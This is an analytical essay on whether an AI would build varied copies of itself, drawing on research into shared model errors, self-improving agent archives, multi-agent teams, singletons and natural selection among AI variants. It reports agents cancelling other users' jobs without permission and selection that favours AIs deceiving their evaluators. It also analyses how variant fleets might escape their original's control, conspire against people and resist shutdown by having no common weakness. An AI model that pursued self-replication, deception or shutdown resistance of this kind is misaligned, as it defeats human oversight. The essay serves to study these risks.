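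Shared errors also make models poor judges of each other. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade others, that model overrated those less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marked shared mistakes as correct. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* concludes that unanimity in an unfamiliar situation may be a warning sign. An AI that relied on its variants to check each other would need to allow for shared errors.

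Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen language model to rank the same job applicants and then interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had ranked them at random. Part of that difference is reasonable, because some applicants suit the job badly, but the result also shows that rankings from 20 separately chosen models can be far from independent.

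### Different words, same mistake

A language model normally chooses its words partly at random, so two identical copies seldom write the same answer. Whether this variation protects against errors depends on what causes them. Suppose a model gets one question in ten wrong. If its errors are random, a majority vote of three copies will correct most of them. But if it always fails on the same tenth of the questions, the vote will be wrong as often as a single copy, even if the copies phrase their answers differently.

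Voting can even make things worse. Suppose one question in eight is hard, and the model gives the same wrong answer to those 80% of the time but always gets the others right. It still gets one question in ten wrong overall, but a vote of three copies is wrong on 11.2% of questions, because on hard questions the majority usually favours the mistake. Yet if ten copies try each question, all ten fail on only 1.3%. Random variation is therefore very useful to an AI that can recognise a correct answer, for example by running a program to see if it works, and much less useful to one that can only count votes.

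Most research on variety looks at open-ended requests, which have no correct answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 such requests to more than 70 language models and collected 50 answers per request from each. They measured how similar the answers were with software that turns each text into a list of numbers, giving similar lists to texts with similar meanings. Two texts with the same meaning score close to 1, and answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

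When one model answered the same request several times, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between two different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two of Alibaba's Qwen models produced the same nine-word motto.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that unrelated requests are too easy a comparison, because two answers to the same request share a topic and format even when they say different things. Using Jiang and colleagues' data, they found that answers expressing different ideas still had a typical similarity of about 0.7, and that 20–32% of such pairs scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence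 remains, though much less than the first comparison suggested.

They also collected 750 metaphors for time from 15 newer models, and 80% of the metaphors compared time to a river. People might do the same, since the comparison is ancient, and neither study has a reliable sample of human answers. The lack of human data matters less for an AI choosing variants than for a debate about human creativity, because the AI needs to know whether its copies differ from each other, and the models mostly gave similar answers to this request.

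Other studies using simpler tests also found that different models often give the same answer. In *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, Parikh (2026) asked 44 models to pick a word four times each, and 27 of them said "serendipity" at least once. *The One-Word Census* (2026) put 96 one-word questions to 105 models. On 28 of the questions, a single answer made up at least 80% of replies.

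Models from different companies may also be growing more alike. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) compared 68 models that 12 companies released between March 2023 and July 2026. When models were asked for unusual uses for everyday objects such as a shoe, the average distance between answers from different companies' models, measured as 1 minus their similarity, fell from about 0.50 for the earliest releases to below 0.40 for the latest. On Jiang and colleagues' requests, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. To check that a few companies with many models didn't account for the result, the researchers redrew the sample 1,000 times with one model per family in each period, and the trend was downward every time.

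The second decline is small, and each model answered each request only once. Patel and colleagues also can't say why it happened. Companies may be using the same training data, or training their models on each other's output. None of these results concerns mistakes. Answering "serendipity" isn't an error, and two models that both suggest using a shoe as a plant pot may still fail on different chess positions.

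### Ways of making copies differ

The easiest way to vary copies is to raise the temperature, which makes the model more likely to choose unlikely words. Jiang and colleagues doubled it to 2.0 and added a filter, called min-p, that removes the least plausible words. Extreme repetition became rarer, but 61% of pairs of responses still had a similarity above 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues argued that there is no good evidence that min-p increases variety, so its failure is weak evidence about other methods.

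They instead tested five rewordings of the prompt, such as asking for an original metaphor that avoids clichés, on 12 topics and 15 models. All five increased the spread of the answers by most of their measures. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share of the answers they could classify fell from 48% to about 35%. But the number of different ideas, adjusted for how common each one was, rose only from 3.3 to about 4.0, a change that could easily be due to chance. The rewordings clearly changed how the models wrote and made the most common idea less dominant, but it is less clear that they led to new ideas.

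A role is a prompt that gives a copy its own job, such as programmer or tester. It can lead a copy to look for faults that the others ignore, but the copy still has only the abilities and knowledge of the underlying model.

Fine-tuning, or further training on selected examples, changes a model's weights but not necessarily its mistakes. In one example from Kim and colleagues, a Llama model that Meta had adapted to handle images as well as text gave the same wrong answer as a closely related text-only model on 97% of the questions both missed. This is only one pair, but it shows that models with different weights and abilities can still fail almost identically. Further training can also reduce variety. According to *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026), researchers have most consistently blamed the loss of variety in models' output on post-training, the stage that turns a model trained on raw text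 into an assistant.

Using a different base model is the most thorough change. *Semantic Variability of Replies Across LLMs* (2026) compared replies to the same messages in a conversation. When the models weren't shown the earlier conversation, replies from the same model had an average similarity of 0.75 to 0.78, while replies from different models averaged 0.44 to 0.60. Jiang and colleagues found a much smaller gap between same-model and different-model similarity, so the benefit of switching models seems to depend on the task. Switching models is also the only one of these methods that Kim and colleagues tested on a large scale for its effect on shared errors, and they still found 42–60% agreement on wrong answers, which is a lot. When coding agents repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment, models from different companies also made the same mistake about circles.

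Jiang and Schaeffer's results on sampling and prompts are about how similar answers are, not about errors, so an AI could not use them to work out how much safer a new temperature or prompt would make its group of copies. To find out, it would have to test its variants on problems with known answers and count how often they failed on the same problem.

### Keeping an archive of variants

Some systems already produce many variants of themselves while searching for a better design. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that rewrites its own code. The system starts with one agent and stores every later version that can still edit code. At each step it picks a version from this archive, and that version writes a modified version of itself. The system is more likely to pick versions with high scores and few offspring, but even low-scoring ones have some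 chance.

After 80 steps, the agent's success rate on SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks, had risen from 20% to 50%. The researchers also ran the system without the archive, so that it always modified its latest working version. That run made very little progress because each bad change became the starting point for the next one. In the run with the archive, two of the best agent's ancestors had done worse than their own parents.

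A later system also lets the agent change how it makes improvements. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests this system on predicting whether a conference would accept a research paper and on writing the scoring rule used to train a simulated robot. The table gives the median result of five runs on each task.

| Version | Paper prediction | Robot training |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.00 | 0.06 |
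| Full system | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| Without the archive | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| With a fixed method of improvement | 0.00 | 0.21 |

The starting agent scored zero on paper prediction because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the full system's gain came from fixing the format. Results without the archive varied widely, with a confidence interval for paper prediction of 0 to 0.56, but the full system still did significantly better on both tasks.

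These experiments are good evidence that keeping old versions helps a search, but weaker evidence that variety itself helps. An archive preserves unusual designs, but it also lets the system return to a good version after a bad change. A system that only modifies its latest version loses both benefits.

The archived agents were also less varied than you might expect from their number. In both systems the underlying language models stayed fixed and the agents changed only the code around them, such as their tools, instructions and working methods, so a blind spot in the model could have affected every agent in the archive. As with the one bold chess designer who helped nine cautious ones, the variety helped because the researchers could try many designs and use the best, but they did not keep the others running in case the best one failed.

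*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes several successors, including the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how well an agent's whole line of descendants performs.

### Identical copies in a team

Copies of the same model can behave quite differently in a group than one does alone. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same software tasks to single agents and to teams of one manager and eight programmers. Every agent in a team ran on the same Claude model.

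In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. They were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient at $1,000 or less, but no program could do both. The researchers repeated most set-ups about 30 times. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model they tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 or less for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.1. In a second task, recommending news articles without promoting misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points.

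The main cause in the sepsis task seems to have been diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to somebody else. Teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice the patients it missed and try to fix it. Differences in these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap in this task, but explained the gap in the news task much less well.

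Having the agents, which were similar copies, review each other's work did not reliably help. The best remedy was to give one programmer a different job, making it responsible for the safety of the whole system, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements. In the sepsis task, this brought the teams back to the level of a single agent.

An AI could therefore be wrong to assume that it can learn how all its exact copies will behave by testing one. The test would show what a copy does alone, but not what it does when eight others might deal with the problem. All the models in this study came from Anthropic, so other companies' models may behave differently.

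*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams of agents that each worked for a different person with a single coordinator that worked for everyone, using five models and 77 scenarios. In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible result, compared with 30% for a team whose agents could message each other and 7% for a team whose agents couldn't communicate.

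Larger teams also left more agents idle. With GPT-5.6-sol, the share of agents that ever did anything fell from 82% in teams of four to 25% in teams of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents often cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without permission, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so what helped the group sometimes hurt individual users.

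Teams of four and eight separate agents beat the coordinator when the researchers added a leader and told it to rank the jobs by value. In another setting, where agents booked urgent patients into a full clinic, clearer instructions raised the Opus 5 teams' success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for the coordinator. Much of the separate agents' shortfall therefore came from how they divided the work and understood their instructions.

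Neither study compared teams built on one model with teams built on several, so they don't show whether varied copies would work together better or worse than identical ones.

### Would agents choose to be different?

A few of these studies come close to testing parts of the question, but none gives an agent a goal and some spare computers, then lets it decide whether its copies should differ. None tests whether agents would spread a portfolio across several investments, or match their choices to the odds as Brennan and Lo's mixers do.

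Ten copies of the chess AI might each have to pick one of ten websites without communicating, when each website has enough opponents for only one copy. If they all follow the same fixed rule, they go to the same website. If each picks at random, they cover an average of 6.5 websites. If each has an 80% chance of picking the same favourite, as many models do in the one-word tests, the average falls to 2.8.

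Schaeffer and colleagues tried something like this in one of their rewordings, where they told each model to consider which metaphor most language models would produce and then choose a different approach. The answers spread out more, but the number of ideas did not clearly increase. Similar models may avoid the same obvious answer and then settle on the same second choice. The researchers didn't reward the models for differing from each other, so this tested instruction-following, not strategy.

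Kim and colleagues cite a theoretical model by Raghavan in which a player gains by being both accurate and different from its rivals. Such a player may do better with a noisier model, or with one its rivals don't use, than with the most accurate model available. This result gives a reason to differ, but it does not show that today's agents would act on it.

The closest evidence comes from an additional experiment in *Hyperagents*. In the main experiments, the researchers had fixed the rule for choosing which archived agent to modify next. Here they started with a random choice and let the agents rewrite the rule. In all five runs, the agents soon wrote one that combined an agent's score with a bonus for having few offspring. The bonus was proportional to

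√(log(total offspring + 1) / (this agent's offspring + 1)).

When the archive holds 50 offspring, an agent with no offspring gets a bonus about three times as large as an agent with nine does. Later versions of the rule added bonuses for diversity, and some runs explored more when progress stalled.

The average score across the two tasks was 0.43 with random choice, 0.49 with the agents' own rules and 0.53 with the researchers' rule, but differences this small could be due to chance. The agents wrote rules that favoured neglected and unusual variants because their task was to find better-performing agents. They were deciding which designs to develop next, and had no reason to keep a mixed group running as protection against a shared failure.

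## Would hedging leave one agent in charge or many?

An AI that built varied copies would have to stay in charge of them or accept that it might not. The copies would not have to be alike for it to stay in charge. As Bostrom defines it, a singleton must be able to prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and to control the main features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A world dictatorship could be a singleton, but so could a democratic republic whose citizens want very different things. Bostrom adds that a superintelligent singleton might increase its internal diversity if that helped it reach its goals.

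The variants can differ in their designs and goals. This is separate from whether they have independent power, meaning that the original could not stop them if it objected to what they did.

| Designs | Goals | Can the original overrule the variants? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alike or varied | Shared | Yes | One agent in charge |
| Alike or varied | Different | Yes | One agent in charge of parts that pull in different directions |
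| Alike or varied | Shared | No | A federation, whose members cooperate because they want the same thing |
| Alike or varied | Different | No | Rivals, unless they can agree on terms and enforce them |

If such a federation ran the world, Bostrom would call it a singleton too, because he counts individuals who share the same values as one agency in a broad sense.

Giving the original the power to overrule every variant weakens the hedge, because a failure in that power could affect all of them at once. The mixed fleet of designs A and B had a 0.5% chance per year of losing every copy. If the original adds a switch that can shut down any copy, and each year there is a 2% chance that a bug or a hacker triggers it for all of them, the annual chance of total loss rises to about 2.5%. The switch is then worth having only if, without it, the variants would have more than a 2% chance per year of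 ruining the project.

### Can one agent manage its own variety?

Bostrom thinks that a singleton could avoid harmful kinds of evolution by "deliberately reshaping the fitness function for the population", that is, by deciding what makes individuals multiply. An AI could do this by choosing how many copies of each variant to run, instead of letting the most successful variants copy themselves. Bostrom also suggests that a good singleton might keep different societies in different regions so that one bad system could not ruin everything, which would be a hedge under a single authority.

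Bostrom argues that a singleton with good enough surveillance and other security technology could last forever. But a singleton can by definition block every internal threat, so it can safely build any variant it likes. This does not show that an AI with an ordinary fleet of copies has such power, or would keep it after building variants it could not fully predict. Bostrom considers it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. He points to the long trend from small bands to nation states and international bodies, though he notes that cryptography might make central control harder.

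The Manhattan Project shows that one authority can manage competing designs for a time. Its leaders developed two types of atomic bomb at once because they were not sure which would work better. The teams did not become rival powers, but they depended on the same government for money and materials, and they had a common enemy.

### Do variants turn into factions?

Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* argues that an agent which took over the world would soon break up. An agent cannot always tell which of two strategies is better just by thinking. A superintelligence choosing between something like today's heavy industry and self-replicating nanotechnology, for example, might need to build both on a large scale to compare them. The two systems would then compete for space and resources. Specialised departments would also develop conflicting interests, even if they agreed on ultimate values. An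 outside enemy can force factions to cooperate, but an agent that had taken over the world would have none.

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) describes a mild case of such conflict. The US Department of Agriculture campaigned for Americans to eat more cheese while the Food and Drug Administration was urging them to eat less saturated fat. The two agencies worked against each other, but neither became independent of the government. Hendrycks adds that trusted subordinates sometimes overthrow leaders, and that an AI's sub-agents might similarly subvert the goal it gave them.

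A shared goal would make fighting less attractive to variants. Suppose two variants of the chess AI each control half of its computers, and each believes that its own design wins 60% of games and the other's 40%. If they leave each other alone, each expects the fleet to win 50% of its games. A fight would destroy a tenth of the computers and leave the winner with the rest. A variant that cares about the whole fleet's wins should attack only if its chance of victory is above 78%, because if the attacker lost, the other variant would still win some games for the fleet. If one variant cared only about chess and the other only about checkers, a chance above 56% would be enough to justify an attack.

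If a fight would destroy more than a sixth of the computers, attacking a variant with the same goal would never be worthwhile. Palladium is therefore right that shared values do not rule out conflict, but they can make it much rarer. The variants could also agree in advance to test both designs and accept the result. This would be harder if the original AI had given them different beliefs as a hedge, because they might interpret the same result differently.

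Palladium's examples come mostly from human institutions, whose members care about their careers and families as well as the institution's aims. Copies of an AI might have no such private interests, although Salib expects training to produce some. Palladium also cites theorems about the limits of formal reasoning, including Löb's, but says only that they seem "suggestive". These theorems would not stop an AI that acts on probabilities from trusting a variant of itself.

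### Minds spread over long distances

One goal might lead to many different minds even if they never became rivals. An AI that makes paperclips can't foresee every threat to them, and paperclips can't defend themselves. The AI therefore has a reason to build minds that can deal with surprises, and to station them close enough to the paperclips to respond in time. A distant mind that waited for orders could act too late, because a signal takes about a tenth of a second to travel halfway round the world by optical fibre, between 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, and more than four years to reach the nearest star beyond the Sun.

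These minds would also use fewer resources if each carried only the knowledge and tools that suited its surroundings. The result would be many minds that made their own decisions and differed from place to place, all working to make paperclips. Many other goals would lead to the same result, because almost any project on that scale could face unexpected threats.

The argument is weak on Earth. A delay of a tenth of a second matters in high-speed share trading, but for most purposes the original could still overrule a copy on the other side of the world. A colony near another star could drift from its goals and not receive the original's response for more than eight years. By then it might have built defences or thousands of copies of itself. The original would need to make successors that stayed loyal in circumstances it had never imagined.

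Colonies too far apart to affect each other could each be a singleton by Bostrom's definition, but there would be no singleton if independent colonies were within reach of one another. Long distances therefore make a federation more likely than central rule, and the federation would last only as long as its members kept the same goal.

### From variants to natural selection

Variants can displace one another even if none is disloyal. Hendrycks uses three conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out: individuals vary, later individuals resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. A fleet of varied copies meets the first condition and copying software meets the second, so selection begins as soon as some variants multiply faster than others.

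A variant that multiplies slightly faster than the rest can come to outnumber them, given enough rounds of copying. Suppose one copy in 10,000 belongs to a variant that multiplies 5% faster in each round. After 189 rounds, or about six months at one round a day, that variant makes up half the fleet. With a 1% advantage, it would take about two and a half years.

A population's average behaviour can change even if every copy is exact. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) models two AI lineages whose behaviour never changes. One leaves more descendants, so its share of the population grows and the average shifts towards its behaviour.

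The original AI can prevent this by restoring the mix of variants after every round, as the coin flip does for Cooper's rabbits. It loses this protection if it lets variants decide when to copy themselves or gives more computers to whichever variant scores best.

Selecting copies by a badly chosen score can wipe them all out. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) bred tiny language models that reproduce by writing a program that trains the next model. In one experiment, the models that used the fewest resources to reproduce had the best chance of becoming parents. A mutant that barely trained its offspring filled 99 of the 100 parent places in one generation. Those offspring couldn't reproduce, so the whole population died out in the next generation.

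In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris (2026) considers AIs that design their own successors while people decide which ones get computers. If deceiving the evaluators helps an AI reproduce more than its real ability alone would, selection favours both ability and deception. An AI that judged its own variants could have the same problem. Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective tests instead of an evaluator's judgement. Counting chess wins is a fairly objective test of skill, but it does not show whether a variant would stay loyal once it had more power.

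*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that selection may become stronger when AI agents interact with others that are also adapting, especially if they need to compete or cooperate.

### Copying without errors

Selection can favour exact copying, which stops new differences from appearing within a design. In another of Hintze's experiments, each model's weights produced a program that copied those weights with small random changes. Twelve populations independently evolved models in which the line of code that made the changes was disabled. These models never had fatally damaged offspring, so they took over, and their populations could no longer evolve.

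Harris proves a related result. In his model, every program has at least some minimum chance of producing a "locked" copy, which can only make further copies of itself. If reproductive success has an upper limit, locked copies eventually make up almost the whole population. For example, suppose no program can more than double its numbers each generation, and 5% of every unlocked program's offspring are locked. The unlocked programs can then multiply by at most 1.9 per generation, while a locked line at the limit doubles. Over 100 generations, the locked line grows about 169 times as much. Without an upper limit, new unlocked designs may keep overtaking the locked ones.

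This would keep designs stable, but it could also remove the hedge. Each program in Harris's model has a fixed level of success, so the model includes no rare disaster that only an unusual design survives. A real fleet might go many years without such a disaster. If selection were left to run during that time, it could eliminate the variants the AI was keeping in case one came.

The AI might try to copy its goal exactly and vary only its methods. Hintze tried something similar with a lineage of models that had to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. The models varied the 64 letters that controlled this behaviour and copied nearly everything else faithfully. After 107 steps of selection, the lineage had a perfect score, but the code that produced the variation had itself changed at step 97 and could no longer write three of the twelve possible letters.

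In a separate lineage, the models carried 100 facts that had no effect on selection. After 300 steps, 26 of the lines that held these facts had changed. A goal could degrade in the same way if the AI copied it imperfectly and selected variants only for skill.

Error correction can prevent some of this. Suppose the AI keeps three copies of its goal and regularly replaces any copy that differs from the other two. If each copy has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of damage between checks, the chance that at least two are damaged is about 3 in a million. This protects the written goal but not a variant's understanding of it. If a model's goal is spread through its weights, and the AI has retrained those weights to make the model different, the AI has no master copy to compare them with.

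### Can variants keep each other in check?

Hendrycks suggests that cooperating AIs could form a "Leviathan", named after Thomas Hobbes's image of the state, to stop any one of them from seizing control. People have long banded together against would-be tyrants in a similar way. This works only while no single AI is stronger than all the others combined. Hendrycks also warns that the group could conspire against the people it was supposed to protect. Variants could likewise conspire against the original.

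Faster copying can upset the balance among variants. If there are five equally strong variants, any one of them faces four others that are together four times as strong. But if one multiplies 5% faster than the others each round, it outnumbers the other four combined after 29 rounds. The group would therefore have to limit how fast its members copied themselves, and act before one became too strong to stop.

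Hendrycks argues more broadly that natural selection will probably favour selfish AIs, meaning AIs that spread at the expense of others, whatever they intend. He expects the variety to come from companies, armies and individuals adapting AIs to their own needs, and the selection to come from competition among them. This is less of a threat to a single AI that controls how often each variant is copied. Hendrycks also expects varied populations to be more resilient, because their risks are less correlated. But if the AI loses control of the copying, selection can act on the same differences that make its copies resilient.

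### How rivals change the hedge

If other powerful AIs already exist, hedging can make it harder to beat them. Suppose ten AIs compete for a single prize that goes to the highest scorer, with ties broken at random. A cautious AI always scores 70. A bold one has a 30% chance of scoring 90 and otherwise scores 40, so it averages 55. If the other nine are cautious, a cautious AI has a 10% chance of winning and a bold one has a 30% chance.

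If the other nine are all bold and their results are independent, a cautious AI wins only when all nine fail, which happens 4% of the time, while a bold AI has a 10% chance of winning. Each AI is therefore more likely to win if it is bold, whatever the others do, although the average score is lower when they are all bold.

Whether an AI should vary its copies in such a contest depends on how the contest is scored. If the score is the average for the whole fleet, a fleet of half bold and half cautious copies scores either 80 or 55, and wins only 4% of the time against nine bold rivals. If only the fleet's best result counts, ten copies have a 97% chance of at least one success when each tries a different bold idea with an independent chance of working, compared with 30% when they all try the same idea.

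An AI's best choice also depends on whether it is ahead of its rival, and by how much. In Brennan and Lo's gamble, suppose one AI has 60 copies, its rival has 40, and each wants to have more copies than the other after one period. If both choose *a*, the leader stays ahead or they both lose everything. The smaller AI can overtake only by choosing differently, so it may put all its copies on *b* even though *b* is less likely to succeed. To be sure of staying ahead, the leader would need more than 40 copies on each action, or more than 80 in total, and it has only 60. A dominant AI can therefore hedge safely, but one with a close rival can't.

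Strong rivals can also make an AI accept less trustworthy variants. Hendrycks imagines a war in which giving AIs more autonomy carries a 10% risk of losing control of them, while refusing means certain defeat. Leaders might reasonably take the risk. The chess AI could face a similar choice. Without rivals, adding design B for a year would be worthwhile only if the chance of ruinous disloyalty was below about 4.5%. If a rival had a 50% chance of destroying the fleet that year, and adding B would remove that threat, the limit would rise to about 52%.

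### Would rival AIs resemble each other?

Rival AIs might be similar even if there are many of them. Training a leading model from scratch is expensive, so many organisations would probably use or adapt an existing one. Those that did build their own would have good reason to copy a method that had already worked. Competing designs often converge. By the Second World War, for example, the main fighter planes on both sides were mostly metal monoplanes.

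If the same is true of AIs, nearly all of them might be trustworthy, or nearly none. Untrustworthy AIs with similar designs and goals might also find it easy to cooperate. They could wait until they were strong enough to act together, so people would get no warning from an earlier failed attempt.

AIs built from the same model may not act as a single agent. Companies train the same base model further for different jobs, which could change its goals. Human beings are also built much alike and often fail to cooperate. Even identical AIs can come into conflict if each wants the best result for itself or its own user. The evidence that today's models share many mistakes does not show that they share goals. Similarity also makes cooperation easier, so an AI that deliberately varied its copies would lose some of that benefit.

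Shared goals could still favour one large fleet over many small ones. Companies become harder to run as they grow, partly because employees have their own interests and managers have to monitor and reward them. Copies that all wanted the same thing would avoid much of that problem, so a fleet might grow far larger than a company before it became inefficient. It could then outcompete smaller rivals. An AI could vary its copies' designs without losing this advantage, but it would lose much of it by varying their goals.

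The saving would not be complete, since even the identical agents in Srinivasan and colleagues' teams left problems for each other to solve.

### Would many AIs be safer for people?

Bostrom's main worry about a singleton is that "all the eggs are in one basket". If one country adopts a disastrous system, its people can leave, and other countries can overtake it or offer a better example. A bad singleton would have no such outside check. Hendrycks likewise thinks it plausible that a group of AIs with different goals would be less dangerous than a single powerful one.

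*What if there are lots of different AIs?*, from the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, argues that variety does not help people if none of the AIs cares about them. A thousand AIs could each have a slightly different goal that leaves people out. If one AI in ten did care, those AIs might be able to bargain for a share of the future on people's behalf, but it argues that current training methods are nowhere near reliable enough to make one in ten care.

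The chance that at least one of many AIs would care about people depends on whether their failures to care are independent. If each of 100 AIs had an independent 1% chance of caring, there would be a 63% chance that at least one did. If they all came from the same flawed training method, the chance could be as low as 1%. Even an AI that did care would need enough power to protect people from the other 99.

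A universe full of different minds would not necessarily be a good one either. The local minds guarding the paperclips might have no experiences, or might suffer if suffering made them better guards.

If an AI's goal took no account of people, the varied copies it made as a hedge would probably make people less safe. The copies would differ in design and method but would all work for that goal, so none would have a reason to side with people. Anyone trying to shut them all down would have to find a weakness in every design.
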